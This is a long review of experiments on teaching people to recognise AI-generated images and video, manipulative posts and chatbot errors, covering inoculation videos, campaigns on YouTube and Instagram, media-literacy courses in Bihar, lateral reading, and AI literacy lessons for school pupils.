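The general lesson helped most with the oldest generator and not at all with the two newest. With those two, people who took the lesson also became more likely to call real faces fake. The study had no untrained group, so practice may explain some of the gains, but it cannot easily explain why the two lessons had such different effects.

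The specific lessons worked better, but they would be hard to use outside an experiment. People looking at a profile picture do not know which generator made it, if any, so they would not know which signs to look for. Teachers would also have to update their material whenever a popular generator changed.

When 342 of the participants returned five months later, they were about as accurate as they had been straight after the lesson. This shows that people can remember the signs, but because the new test used the same generators, it doesn't show whether the signs will still be useful for newer ones.

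Pictures from newer generators are sometimes easier to recognise as AI-generated. Before any lesson, people were better at spotting faces from the two newest generators than from the three older ones, probably because a face that looks too perfect is easier to notice than a badly drawn earring. But *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Högemann and colleagues in which people judging everyday scenes, such as landscapes and interiors, did substantially worse with more advanced generators. The "too perfect" look may also not last, especially if people ask for pictures that look like amateur snapshots.

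In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the problem by training 45 people to attend to the overall impression a face gives instead of individual flaws. Generated and human faces tend to give different impressions. Average accuracy on new faces nearly doubled. A separate group that took the test twice without training showed that practice did not explain the improvement, a check that the study of intelligence analysts lacked. An online version worked about as well with people in another country, according to the Australian National University.

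Dawel and colleagues suggest that overall impressions may remain useful for longer than individual flaws. That is plausible, but the faces they used came from StyleGAN3, and faces from newer generators may give a different impression. To test the idea, researchers would have to train people on images from one generator and test them on images from a later one.

### How people do with newer generators

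In 2026, researchers tested how well people who had received no lesson could recognise the output of several newer generators. Portraits were fairly easy to identify. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that people correctly identified 80.4% of portraits from ChatGPT-4o, 88.9% of those from Google's Imagen 3 and 85.7% of real photographs.

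Video was harder. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) showed 87 people 18 real clips and 18 made with Google's Veo 3 and two other generators.

| Kind of clip | Correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Generated by animating a still image | 79% |
| Real footage | 64% |
| Generated by extending the edges of a video | 49% |
| Generated from a written description | 43% |

People judged 57% of the clips generated from written descriptions to be real, compared with 64% of the real clips, so they could hardly tell the two apart. A single accuracy figure for "AI video" can be misleading, because people found it much easier to recognise AI clips made by animating a still image.

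A much larger test, *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), had similar overall results. Three reviewers judged each of 16,038 generated and 1,812 real videos. They recognised 71.9% of the real videos and 60.3% of the generated ones, with large differences between generators. They mistook 22.8% of the real videos for generated ones. The pooled evidence suggests that the public is becoming more suspicious of AI-generated pictures and video, but this has not made people reliable judges of video.

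None of these tests included a lesson, so they do not show whether training would help people judge videos from the latest generators. The results leave plenty of room for improvement, and they show that a lesson would need to cover different kinds of generated video separately.

### Learning how a picture persuades

None of the experiments in this section taught people to recognise the emotional appeals or arguments in an AI-generated image. The closest was one of three general tips in the headline experiment, which told people to notice how information made them feel but warned only about emotional language, not emotional pictures. People who read the three tips did not become significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones.

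Geissler and colleagues cite earlier findings that cues on short videos helped adolescents spot misinformation tactics on TikTok, and that explaining how someone had altered an image made people less likely to believe its message. These findings suggest that such teaching is possible, but neither shows that people can learn to resist emotional bait in generated pictures.

People who recognise an image as AI-generated may still share it. In Geissler and colleagues' first experiment, people who had no lesson were willing to share about 15% of the generated images they correctly identified. Some may have wanted to share them as jokes or curiosities, and there is nothing wrong with that. But a picture can change how people feel about a politician even if they know it is fake. Weikmann and colleagues criticise studies for measuring only whether people find an image credible, which misses changes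 in attitude.

An experiment on persuasion would need to vary how people use an image separately from where it came from. For an appeal after a flood, the pictures might be:

| | Fair use | Misleading use |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | This week's flood, with an accurate caption | A flood from 2011, captioned as this week's |
| Generated image | An illustration labelled as such, next to accurate figures | An invented scene presented as a photograph |

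Researchers could teach one group to look for flaws in a picture and another to ask what it makes them feel and what it proves. They could then give everyone real money to donate or keep. If each kind of training works as intended, the first group should donate less in response to both generated images, including the honest illustration, and the second group should donate less in response to both misleading pictures, including the old photograph, which has no flaws to find.

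## Do the effects last and carry over to real social media feeds?

In most of the experiments described so far, people took a lesson and then a test in the same sitting. On social media, no one tells them to look for manipulation, and they may not need the lesson until weeks later. Psychologists use the term "transfer problem" for the difficulty of using knowledge in a new setting.

Short videos have helped people name a persuasive technique when asked, even on YouTube and perhaps on Instagram. There is little evidence that the videos change what people do while scrolling, and the benefits can fade within days if nothing reinforces them.

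These studies taught people to recognise emotional manipulation and similar techniques in general, and did not test them on AI-generated posts. The findings on how often people apply a lesson unprompted, and how quickly they forget it, probably also hold for AI-generated posts, because people reading a feed have to remember and apply the lesson themselves whoever wrote the posts. The size of the effects may differ, since AI can persuade with many facts instead of emotional language.

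### Two videos on YouTube

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five animated videos with Google's Jigsaw, each about a minute and a half long (*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, 2022). The videos covered emotional language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. Each followed the usual inoculation pattern, with a harmless example such as a clip from the cartoon *Family Guy*.

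In six online experiments with 6,464 Americans, participants watched one of these videos or an unrelated one, then rated ten invented posts. Each post had a manipulative and a neutral version, and participants saw one of the two at random. The videos improved people's ability to tell the two kinds apart by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. They had less effect on which posts people said they would share (0.10 to 0.34).

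The researchers then ran the videos on emotional language and false dichotomies as advertisements on YouTube. About 967,000 people watched one for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, some of them answered a single question, which showed a headline and asked them to complete "This headline contains…" with one of four options. For the emotional headlines, the options were a command, emotional language, a false dichotomy and none of these. Similar users who had not seen the advertisements answered the same questions, and the two groups together gave 22,632 answers.

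Viewers recognised the technique about 5% more often. The effect size was 0.09, just below the 0.10 the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The false-dichotomy video had a larger effect (0.13) than the emotional-language video (0.05).

The emotional-language video helped with two of its three headlines, about a neglected hospital patient and a "horrific" television programme. It made almost no difference to answers about the third, which praised an airline for something "SO heartwarming". The researchers designed the video to warn about language that provokes anger or outrage, so some viewers may not have applied it to a pleasant emotion. If so, the lesson did not carry over even to another kind of emotional headline.

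Every headline in the YouTube survey contained a technique, so the results cannot show whether people got better at spotting techniques or just became more suspicious of headlines in general. The survey also did not measure behaviour, because YouTube does not release data on what people watch.

### Campaigns that reached millions

Google had already begun using such videos on a much larger scale. In autumn 2022, Jigsaw ran six videos about attempts to blame Ukrainian refugees for the cost of living or portray them as violent, showing them in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. According to Jigsaw's *Defanging Disinformation Campaigns in Central & Eastern Europe*, the videos reached nearly a quarter of Poles and a third of Czechs and Slovaks in two weeks. Campaigns in Germany and Indonesia followed in 2023.

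The largest campaign ran before and after the European Parliament elections of June 2024. Moonshot, a company that works against online harms, ran it with Google and Jigsaw and describes it in *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe*. In three 50-second cartoons, a detective looked for signs of scapegoating, discrediting (damaging someone's reputation with misleading claims) and decontextualisation (taking information out of context). This campaign is the closest to the subject of AI because Moonshot's definition of decontextualisation includes "AI-generated content without context". But the published results cover decontextualisation as a whole, with no separate figures for AI-generated content.

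Moonshot reports that the videos reached over 120 million people and that at least 1.5 million of them became better at recognising manipulation. The audiences it lists for the separate videos add up to about 124 million, so Moonshot may have counted people once for each video they saw.

The figure of 1.5 million is an estimate based on one-question YouTube surveys of 304,565 people in four countries. On average, the share of correct answers was 1.53% higher among viewers than among people who had not seen the videos. Moonshot multiplied the gain for each video by the number of people the video reached. In its example, a gain of 2.1% among a million viewers counts as 21,000 people with increased resilience. This assumes that everyone reached would have answered like the people surveyed, and it treats a correct answer within 48 hours as resilience. The discrediting video had no effect in Germany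 or Poland, and the scapegoating video had no effect in Poland.

Moonshot later tested the videos online with more than 19,000 people in 12 countries. This test was more informative than the YouTube question because it used both manipulative and non-manipulative items, and viewers became better at telling them apart. But the scapegoating video improved this ability by 3.7% among people with more education and only 0.6% among those with less, so a campaign that reaches almost everyone could still mostly help people who need it less.

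### When nobody asks the question

Both YouTube surveys told people what to look for. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would use the lesson without that prompt. It used Yourfeed, a mock social media site where participants scroll through posts and can like or share them. In an initial experiment without a lesson, people shared negative posts more and liked positive posts more, much as they do on real platforms.

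The researchers then ran four randomised experiments with 3,832 participants, whom they told to browse the feed as they usually would. Partway through, a video interrupted them, either the emotional-language video from the YouTube study or one about bananas, freezer burn or curling.

| Participants | Posts in the feed | Effect of the lesson on sharing emotional posts |
|---|---|---|
| 953 | 120 real tweets | None detected |
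| 962 | 80 real tweets | None detected |
| 951 | 80 invented posts, with five manipulation techniques among them | None detected |
| 966 | 54 invented posts, with emotional language as the only technique | Reduced (d = 0.16) |

The lesson reduced sharing only when every post was invented and the only manipulative posts used the technique it had taught. That reduction was close to the one Roozenbeek and colleagues had found with the same video (d = 0.21). Their participants saw posts one at a time, so scrolling alone did not seem to cancel the lesson's effect. Wang and colleagues think the other content distracted people from the lesson. The video did not reliably change how many emotional posts people liked in any experiment, and the results for how long they looked at posts were inconclusive.

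The experiments with real tweets are weaker evidence against the lesson than they seem, because software selected the tweets for their positive, negative or neutral tone, and an emotional tweet is not necessarily manipulative. Someone who watched the video and then shared a cheerful tweet about a holiday may still have learned the lesson. A lesson that put people off all emotional posts would arguably be worse than one that had no effect.

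The experiment with five techniques is harder to dismiss because its feed included clear examples of emotional manipulation, and the video still did not reduce how often people shared them. Participants may have missed the manipulation, or noticed it and shared the posts anyway. The researchers did not ask whether participants had noticed it, because the question would have prompted them to look for it.

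In other ways, the conditions made the lesson more likely to work. Participants could not skip the video, most watched it with the sound on, and they returned to the feed immediately afterwards. People on a real platform would probably pay less attention.

Some experiments with simulated platforms have had better results. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, showed real misinformation posts to 2,430 people in the United Kingdom and found that an inoculation lesson reduced engagement with the posts and worked better than tagging posts as false. Wang and colleagues point out that studies of this kind show a single post on a static screen, which makes it clear which post to judge. If they are right, the lesson works when something directs people's attention to the right post, but is hard to use in a feed.

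### The Instagram advertisement

Van der Linden and colleagues tested their 19-second lesson on fearmongering as an advertisement in real Instagram feeds, where it reached 375,597 users in February 2025. Between one and ten days later, some of those who had watched at least half of it saw a poll asking whether an invented headline used fearmongering or a false dilemma. A control group who had not seen the advertisement answered the same poll.

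| Poll | Correct after the advertisement | Correct in the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Within ten days | 59.6% (of 403 people) | 38.2% (of 403 people) |
| Five months later | 66.4% (of 244 people) | 44.0% (of 432 people) |

The gap of 21 percentage points is probably an overestimate, because it is very large for a 19-second video and much larger than any effect found in the YouTube surveys.

The researchers could not assign users to groups at random on Instagram, so they used birth months, with users born in April, July or October forming the control group. This was a sensible substitute, since there is no reason to think that birth month affects how well people spot fearmongering. The main problem is that the researchers then polled only those members of the other group who had chosen to watch half of the advertisement, about 12% of the users it had reached, but did not select the control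 group for any similar interest.

People who choose to watch a video about manipulation may already be better at recognising it. Suppose the advertisement taught nobody anything, and 60% of the people inclined to watch it would have answered correctly anyway, compared with 35% of everyone else. A control group with the usual mix of both would then get about 38% right, as the actual control group did. Interest alone seems unlikely to produce a difference that large, but the study cannot rule out that interest explains much of the gap.

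The response rates add to the uncertainty. Only 0.85% of the advertisement group and 0.34% of the control group answered the first poll. Willingness to answer may have affected the two groups differently, because people who had already watched one advertisement on the subject were more than twice as likely to respond, although Van der Linden and colleagues say it should affect both alike.

The question also measures little. Guessing between two options gives 50%, so the control group did worse than chance. Many of its members evidently preferred "false dilemma", perhaps because the term was unfamiliar and sounded clever. The advertisement may have taught viewers which label to choose without making them better at recognising how a headline influences them. Like the YouTube survey, the question included no honest headline.

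A difference in interest between the two groups would explain the five-month result as well as a lasting lesson would, since such a difference would not fade the way lessons usually do. The follow-up may also have reached different people, since the poll did not identify respondents, and it drew far fewer responses from the advertisement group.

Van der Linden and colleagues also found that 0.31% of impressions in the advertisement group led to a click on a link about inoculation, compared with 0.11% in the control group. Clicks measure behaviour, but people who choose to watch an advertisement would probably click more anyway.

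A fairer experiment would show the control group an unrelated advertisement and poll only the people who watched half of it. The researchers could also poll everyone they had tried to reach. They object, correctly, that this would dilute the effect. If the advertisement raised scores by 21 points among the 12% who watched half of it, and did nothing for the rest, the average gain would be about 2.6 points. That figure is more useful to a government deciding whether to pay for a campaign, and it is much closer to the gains on YouTube.

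### What each side has tested

Van der Linden and colleagues say that simulated feeds, including the one Wang's team used, do not represent how people behave when they see advertisements on a real platform. Wang and colleagues had already objected that the YouTube surveys asked people directly about manipulation. The Instagram poll also asked about it directly.

Both criticisms are fair. The Instagram study shows that a real advertisement can get some people to watch a lesson, at $8.25 per thousand impressions, though only about a tenth of plays reached the halfway point. It does not show that viewers used the lesson without a question prompting them. Wang and colleagues tested that, but with paid participants who had to watch the video and knew they were in a study. Their result is still the better guide to what happens in a feed.

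Google funded the Instagram study, and Google staff have worked on most studies of these videos. Gordon Pennycook, who co-wrote the critical study, has helped to develop accuracy prompts, a competing method. Neither fact explains away the results, but it would help if a team with no stake in either method ran the next test.

### What people posted on Twitter

The best test would measure what people do on a real platform. Supporters of inoculation tried this twice on Twitter (now X), as Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) report in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*. They used advertisements to target some users with a 30-second version of the emotional-language video and others with a video on how children learn. They then compared what the two groups posted and retweeted.

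The researchers found no meaningful difference between the groups. In their first study, for example, links to unreliable news sites made up about 0.47% of the tweets with links in both groups. But we can learn very little about the video from this, because at most 7.5% of the people whose tweets they analysed had seen it, and the researchers could not tell which ones. Twitter's advertising system replaced about 70% of the users on their lists with others it considered similar, and only about a quarter of the rest saw the video.

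If the video had cut viewers' sharing of unreliable links by a fifth, the rate for the whole group would have fallen by only 1.5%. The researchers planned another study to deal with the problem, but the money in their Twitter advertising account disappeared overnight.

Their data were also noisy enough that changing the number of hours they analysed, or the statistical method, could make the video appear to increase or reduce the sharing of angry posts. A team that reported only the most favourable analysis could have claimed that the video worked.

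Roozenbeek and colleagues doubt that a short video could change sharing much even if everyone saw it. They cite research suggesting that most people who share misinformation do so out of partisanship or habit, not by mistake. The video could change sharing only among people who would otherwise share a misleading post by mistake, have watched the video and still remember it when the post appears. It might help others ignore or disbelieve a post, but data on sharing would not show that.

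The same reasoning applies to AI-generated posts. A person who shares a generated picture because it flatters their party may know that it is manipulative. Teaching them the name of the technique is unlikely to stop them.

### How quickly people forget

Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation interventions decay rapidly without an immediate posttest*, found that a test straight after a lesson helps the lesson last. Some participants watched an inoculation video and immediately practised judging posts, while others only watched it. Two days later, those who had practised were still better than a control group at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones (d = 0.42), but those who had only watched were not (d = 0.01). An experiment with a game had very similar results.

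Many experiments test people right after the lesson and again later, so the first test may produce some of the lasting benefit that researchers credit to the lesson. Most people who see a campaign's advertisement online never take a test, so they would miss any benefit that comes from testing.

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments on forgetting, with 11,759 participants. The experiments compared a text about the scientific consensus on climate change, the Bad News game and the emotional-language video. Some participants also had a booster lesson about nine days later. The table gives the advantage over a control group in standard deviations.

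| Lesson | Straight after | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video (fifth experiment) | 0.30 | Not measured | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the booster |

The video's effect can last a month, according to the paper's summary, but everyone in that experiment took a test straight after watching it. According to the paper's discussion section, the effects of the videos and the game lost significance within two weeks without a booster. Together with the findings of Capewell and colleagues, this suggests that watching a video once, with no practice, protects people for days at most.

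The text's effect seems to last longest, but the text had a much easier task than the game. It taught people a single fact, that about 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, and protected them against a message disputing that fact. The game taught six techniques and tested players on unfamiliar posts. An earlier study by Melisa Basol and colleagues, which Maertens and colleagues cite, found that when both formats taught techniques, the effect of text faded faster than that of a game. A text about AI-generated persuasion would also have to teach techniques, so its effect might not last as long as the climate text's.

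The game's results are also based only on ratings of misleading posts, so the initial benefit may partly reflect the general suspicion that other researchers have found in Bad News players.

### Reminders that work

Maertens and colleagues gave participants a quiz on the content of their lesson and asked how motivated they felt to resist misinformation. In all three formats, memory of the lesson best predicted how well people did on the test, and motivation was a weaker predictor. Better memory may not have caused all of the benefit, since people who remembered the lesson may also have paid more attention to the posts in the test.

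The video experiment came closer to separating the two by comparing three boosters. One repeated the original video. Another used emotional music and a warning about manipulative content but did not explain any techniques. The third explained again how to spot emotional manipulation, without the music or the warning. Twenty-nine days after the first lesson, people who had seen this plain explanation outperformed the control group by 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 0.26 for those who had the warning, 0.25 for those who had the repeated video and 0.23 for those who had no booster.

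The warning improved neither memory nor motivation, which fits poorly with McGuire's emphasis on threat. Maertens and colleagues suggest that a threat may help people learn when there is something to learn, but does little by itself. The repeated video improved memory even more than the plain explanation did, but it helped people less in judging posts, so memory of the lesson cannot fully explain how well they judge them.

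These figures come from people who completed all three parts of the study. About 60% of participants dropped out, and those who stayed were probably more conscientious than the average person scrolling past an advertisement.

The easiest way to improve lessons on AI-generated persuasion may be to add a few practice examples at the end and a plain reminder a week or two later. The examples should include both honest and manipulative posts, and some should appear in a mixed feed without a question attached, since that is where the video failed. This would be easy for a teacher who sees the same class every week but hard for an advertiser, because most Instagram users did not watch even ten seconds of a single video.

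## What do longer courses achieve?

Courses of five or six hours, spread over several months, have made school pupils better at judging health claims and websites. In the largest trial, the improvement lasted at least four months. These courses dealt with misinformation in general, not AI. Trials of AI lessons in schools have been smaller and shorter. They measured how sensibly pupils used a chatbot's answers, not whether a chatbot could change their opinions.

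### One session or several

Courses with several sessions had stronger effects than single lessons in *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation*, which pools 49 experiments with 81,155 participants. Across all the experiments, the teaching reduced belief in misinformation by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, improved discernment by 0.76 and reduced the sharing of misinformation by 1.04.

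The figure for sharing is hard to believe. It would mean that the average person who had a lesson did better than about 85% of people who had none. Inoculation videos had much smaller effects on sharing, or none that researchers could detect.

The figure for discernment conflicts with the network meta-analysis of 30 experiments, in which media literacy training made people more suspicious but no more discerning. The two analyses cover different experiments and may also have measured discernment differently. *Countermeasures to misinformation* (Gopalan, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about 400 studies and concluded more cautiously that media literacy programmes show some promise but have mostly worked only against misinformation online.

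The evidence that several sessions work better than one comes from comparing different experiments, which may have differed in other ways. For example, the meta-analysis also found larger effects among college students than among people recruited from websites that pay for small online tasks. Courses lasting several weeks are easier to run with students, so part of the apparent benefit of extra sessions may come from who attended them. A trial could test this by randomly assigning similar people to one session or four.

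### Six hours in Bihar

The best evidence for longer courses comes from Bihar, India's poorest state. Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025), in *Countering Misinformation Early*, worked with a state government agency to teach pupils aged 13 to 18 about misinformation. They enrolled 13,592 pupils in 583 villages and then randomly chose about half of the villages for the course. Pupils in the other villages learned conversational English. Each course had four 90-minute classes in local libraries over 14 weeks.

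The first class covered what misinformation is and the harm it does. The second covered biases in people's thinking and in the news, and the third taught pupils to judge sources and verify claims. In the fourth, pupils acted out how to respond when a parent repeats a false claim at dinner. The course included some teaching about persuasion techniques, because pupils learned to notice emotional language, but it also covered health facts and when to correct other people. All its examples concerned health.

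In the weeks after the last class, pupils judged eight health stories, four true and four false. Only two of the eight had come up in class. About four months after the course, the researchers phoned 2,059 of the pupils and one parent or guardian of each. The table gives the advantage over the English group in standard deviations.

| Skill | Soon after the course | Four months later |
|---|---|---|
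| Pupils telling true health stories from false ones | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Pupils telling true political stories from false ones | Not measured | 0.31 |
| Pupils judging which sources to trust | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Parents telling true health stories from false ones | Not measured | 0.27 |

The political result is the most encouraging for anyone planning a course on AI. The teachers had avoided politics because of the government's involvement, and the political stories spread during India's 2024 election, after the course had ended. The pupils must have applied something general to a subject they had not studied, as pupils would have to do with new arguments from a chatbot.

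Parents improved about as much as their children, though they attended no classes. Amar and colleagues think the pupils' homework and handouts may explain this, since families could read and discuss them. Some families may also have talked about the survey between the two interviews.

Soon after the course, pupils were also slightly more sceptical of true stories. Four months later, their belief in false health stories was still 0.33 standard deviations lower than in the English group, while their belief in true ones was no longer significantly lower. But this is a weak test of whether the course made them cynical, because the true stories in the first survey included statements nearly everyone already believed, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", which even a very suspicious pupil would probably accept.

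Amar and colleagues argue that a little extra scepticism was reasonable in Bihar, because the pupils had tended to trust almost everything, true or false. But Pfänder and Altay found that people tend to doubt true news, so the same course could do more harm elsewhere.

Pupils who took the course judged stories better but were no better at answering questions about the biases it had covered (p = 0.64). The survey came at least two months after the second class, so the pupils may have forgotten the terms but kept the habits. A school that tested only the terms would have wrongly concluded that the course had failed.

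The course had less effect on what pupils were willing to do. The researchers offered them a lottery for a subscription to either a serious newspaper or an entertainment magazine, and invited them to become "truth ambassadors" who would help the local government correct rumours. Overall, the course did not significantly affect these choices. It did make boys, but not girls, more willing to act. Amar and colleagues attribute this difference to social norms that discourage girls from speaking up in public.

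Pupils attended three of the four classes on average. Those who attended only one showed no benefit, and most benefits appeared only among those who attended at least three. This suggests that length matters, but keener pupils attend more classes, which could also explain the difference. The researchers lacked the resources to test courses of different lengths.

The course costs an estimated $4.84 per pupil in India, or less than $1 if existing teachers give the lessons and start-up costs are left out. But in the trial, the partner organisation chose 50 people from 400 applicants, including journalists and fact-checkers, to teach the course instead of using existing teachers. Pupils could also earn a government certificate, so an ordinary school might get weaker results.

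The trial shows that a long course can have lasting effects that carry over to a new subject, but most of the pupils were not using social media or chatbots. Only 11.5% had their own mobile phone, and 19% used the internet.

### Looking up the source instead

Lateral reading, or leaving a page to look up who is behind it, is the main alternative to studying rhetoric. *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022) describes the Stanford University research behind the method. The researchers found that suspect websites fooled professional historians and undergraduates far more often than they fooled professional fact-checkers, who opened new tabs and searched for the source's reputation and connections.

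Andrews gives the example of the International Life Sciences Institute, whose website describes it as a non-profit that provides science to improve health. A few seconds of searching shows that large food companies fund it and that it has long opposed regulation, facts a reader could miss even after studying the website's wording for an hour.

The method is attractive for AI-generated articles because a campaign group can tell a chatbot to remove the flattery and fear from its text, but this does not change what other people have written about the group. However, the group could use AI to fill the web with pages that praise it.

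The Stanford team built a free curriculum, Civic Online Reasoning, around lateral reading. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2019 trial of the curriculum with about 500 high school pupils in a city in the American Midwest. The team trained teachers to give six 50-minute lessons over three months as part of a compulsory course on government. Half the pupils had these lessons and half had the usual ones.

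Pupils who had the lessons became significantly better at judging online sources. According to Andrews, their scores for spotting dubious websites doubled, but only to half of the possible points. Because this compares pupils with their own earlier scores, some of the improvement may come from having taken a similar test before.

The trial also included many pupils but only six schools, and the researchers assigned whole schools to the new or usual lessons, according to Education Week (2020). With three pairs of similar schools, the school with the new lessons would do better in every pair about one time in eight even if the lessons had no effect. A good principal or an unusual year at one school could also affect hundreds of pupils at once.

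The Stanford team tested a curriculum that it had developed itself, and Google's charitable arm paid for the study. *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, by Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, also provides support. It studied 2,278 pupils who took a course called CTRL-F, but only 316 of them were in classes that the researchers could compare with classes that had the same teachers and did not take the course.

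### Searching for the claim

A German trial published in 2026 tested shorter lessons on a nationally representative sample of 2,666 adults. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* compared a lesson on looking up a news outlet with one on searching for a particular claim. Both slightly improved discernment, though some of the improvements were too small to distinguish from chance. People in both groups also searched for more information.

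Two weeks later, the groups that had the lessons were no longer distinguishable from the control group. Discernment had improved in every group, including the control group, which may have caught up through practice with the test. So people had not necessarily forgotten the lessons.

On average, the lesson on lateral reading reduced trust in untrustworthy sources, while the lesson on searching for claims increased trust in trustworthy ones. The second result is unusual and welcome, because many lessons in this field work mainly by making people doubt more.

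Earlier research found that people who search online to check a false story can come to believe it more, perhaps because the search leads them to other sites that repeat it. The German trial found no sign of this. To prevent it, the Stanford lessons teach pupils to read through the list of results before opening any, and to remember that a top result can still be unreliable.

The lesson on searching for claims is probably more useful with chatbots than the lesson on looking up outlets, because a chatbot's answer often has no author or publisher to investigate. The reader has to pick a claim and search for it instead, which is slow when a conversation contains dozens of claims. The trial did not test either lesson on a chatbot's answers.

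### Teaching pupils to question a chatbot

The best-known trial of AI teaching in schools is also one of the smallest. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) analysed results from 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. Half spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well. The others read only a short introduction to ChatGPT.

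All the pupils then tried eight maths puzzles, each with an answer recommended by ChatGPT. Four of these answers were wrong but looked convincing. For each puzzle, pupils decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer or work out their own.

| Group | Followed wrong advice | Ignored correct advice |
|---|---|---|
| Short introduction | 56% | 19% |
| AI literacy text | 49% | 37% |

The difference for wrong advice could easily be due to chance, but the difference for correct advice was statistically significant (p = 0.025). By these averages, pupils who read the full text made the right choice about ChatGPT's advice 57% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the others. The text seems to have made its readers warier in general, as lesson A did in the worked example on discernment, although the trial is too small to establish that.

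Pupils who read the text also felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, so anyone judging the lesson by a survey of their opinions would have called it a success. The result is only weak evidence against AI courses, though, because the pupils read for just four minutes, and knowing that ChatGPT makes mistakes does not help someone find the mistake in a geometry problem.

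Adults had similar trouble in experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, in which they classified shapes with advice from an AI system that became less and less accurate. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse, according to TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*.

A two-hour workshop in France had better results. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, taught pupils aged 13 to 15 how language models work and why they fail. In small groups, the pupils then predicted whether a prompt (an instruction to a chatbot) would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

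Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information. The researchers did not tell the pupils this.

| What pupils did | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 67% | 52% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 79% | 74% |
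| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete prompt | 28% | 59% |
| Average score for final answers, out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The best result is that pupils who took the workshop went back and asked the chatbot follow-up questions, so they had not simply become reluctant to use it. There is less evidence that they became better at telling good prompts from bad ones (d′ was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it, p = 0.15).

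The researchers could not assign pupils to the workshop at random, so they assigned them by class timetable. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and those who took it may have been keener. These problems could explain the small difference in scores, but probably not pupils asking follow-up questions twice as often.

The trial by Clerc and colleagues shows that a short course can change how pupils use AI two days later, but not that it would protect them from persuasion. They did not try to teach pupils to notice flattery or to check facts elsewhere, and the chatbot was not set up to persuade anyone. The habit the course taught could still be useful, because a pupil who routinely asks "what have you left out?" may get a one-sided chatbot to give the other side, unless its instructions prevent this.

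The pupils' ratings of their own knowledge and attitudes did not predict how they used the chatbot or how well they did. Self-ratings were also a poor guide in Fan and colleagues' experiment. In other research, people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than novices did, according to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*. To find out whether its AI course works, a school should watch what pupils do with a chatbot.

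### Chatbots as teachers

A long course takes many hours of a teacher's time, and chatbots could reduce this by providing some of the practice. Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, built MindFort, a system in which a chatbot acts as a debating partner. It questions something true that the learner believes, such as a fact about dental hygiene, and leads the learner to refute common misconceptions. This method is close to McGuire's original inoculation.

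The researchers analysed results from 61 adults. Each person read four persuasive but misleading articles: one after a lesson with the chatbot, one after reading a supportive essay, one after writing their own refutations, and one without any teaching beforehand. After each article, they rated their certainty about the original fact on a 15-point scale.

The article reduced certainty by 0.5 points after the chatbot lesson, compared with 2.2 points after no lesson, 1.8 after the essay and 1.6 after the writing task. Szabó and colleagues conclude that the chatbot lesson worked, but the differences between the four conditions were not statistically significant overall (p = 0.09). In a model that accounted for differences between people and topics, the chatbot lesson's advantage over no lesson shrank to 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

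The averages are also inconsistent. Certainty rose by 0.24 points during the chatbot lesson and fell by 0.5 after the article, a net loss of about 0.3, but the published loss for the whole session is 1.35. The researchers probably removed different outliers from each calculation. By the whole-session figures, people who read the essay lost the least certainty (0.54 points), so it is too early to say that debating with a chatbot is better than reading.

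*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which surveyed 5,432 registered voters shortly before the 2024 American presidential election and 4,385 of them again about a week after it. GPT-4o prepared refutations of rumours about either voting by non-citizens or errors in voter rolls. About nine in ten participants talked to a chatbot and the rest read an article. A control group received AI-generated material on other aspects of voting, and everyone then read real articles that spread the rumours.

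The refutations reduced agreement with the rumours by 0.32 points on a 0-to-10 scale, and by 0.20 points after the election. They also reduced belief in rumours on the topic that participants had not learned about, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 later. The lessons worked better on rumours they did not cover, possibly because participants had just read articles promoting the rumours they had learned about, which would have increased their agreement again.

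Articles reduced belief in the rumours about as well as the chatbot did. The article groups had only 624 people, so the experiment could have missed a small difference. Still, a school or election office could reasonably start with the cheaper article.

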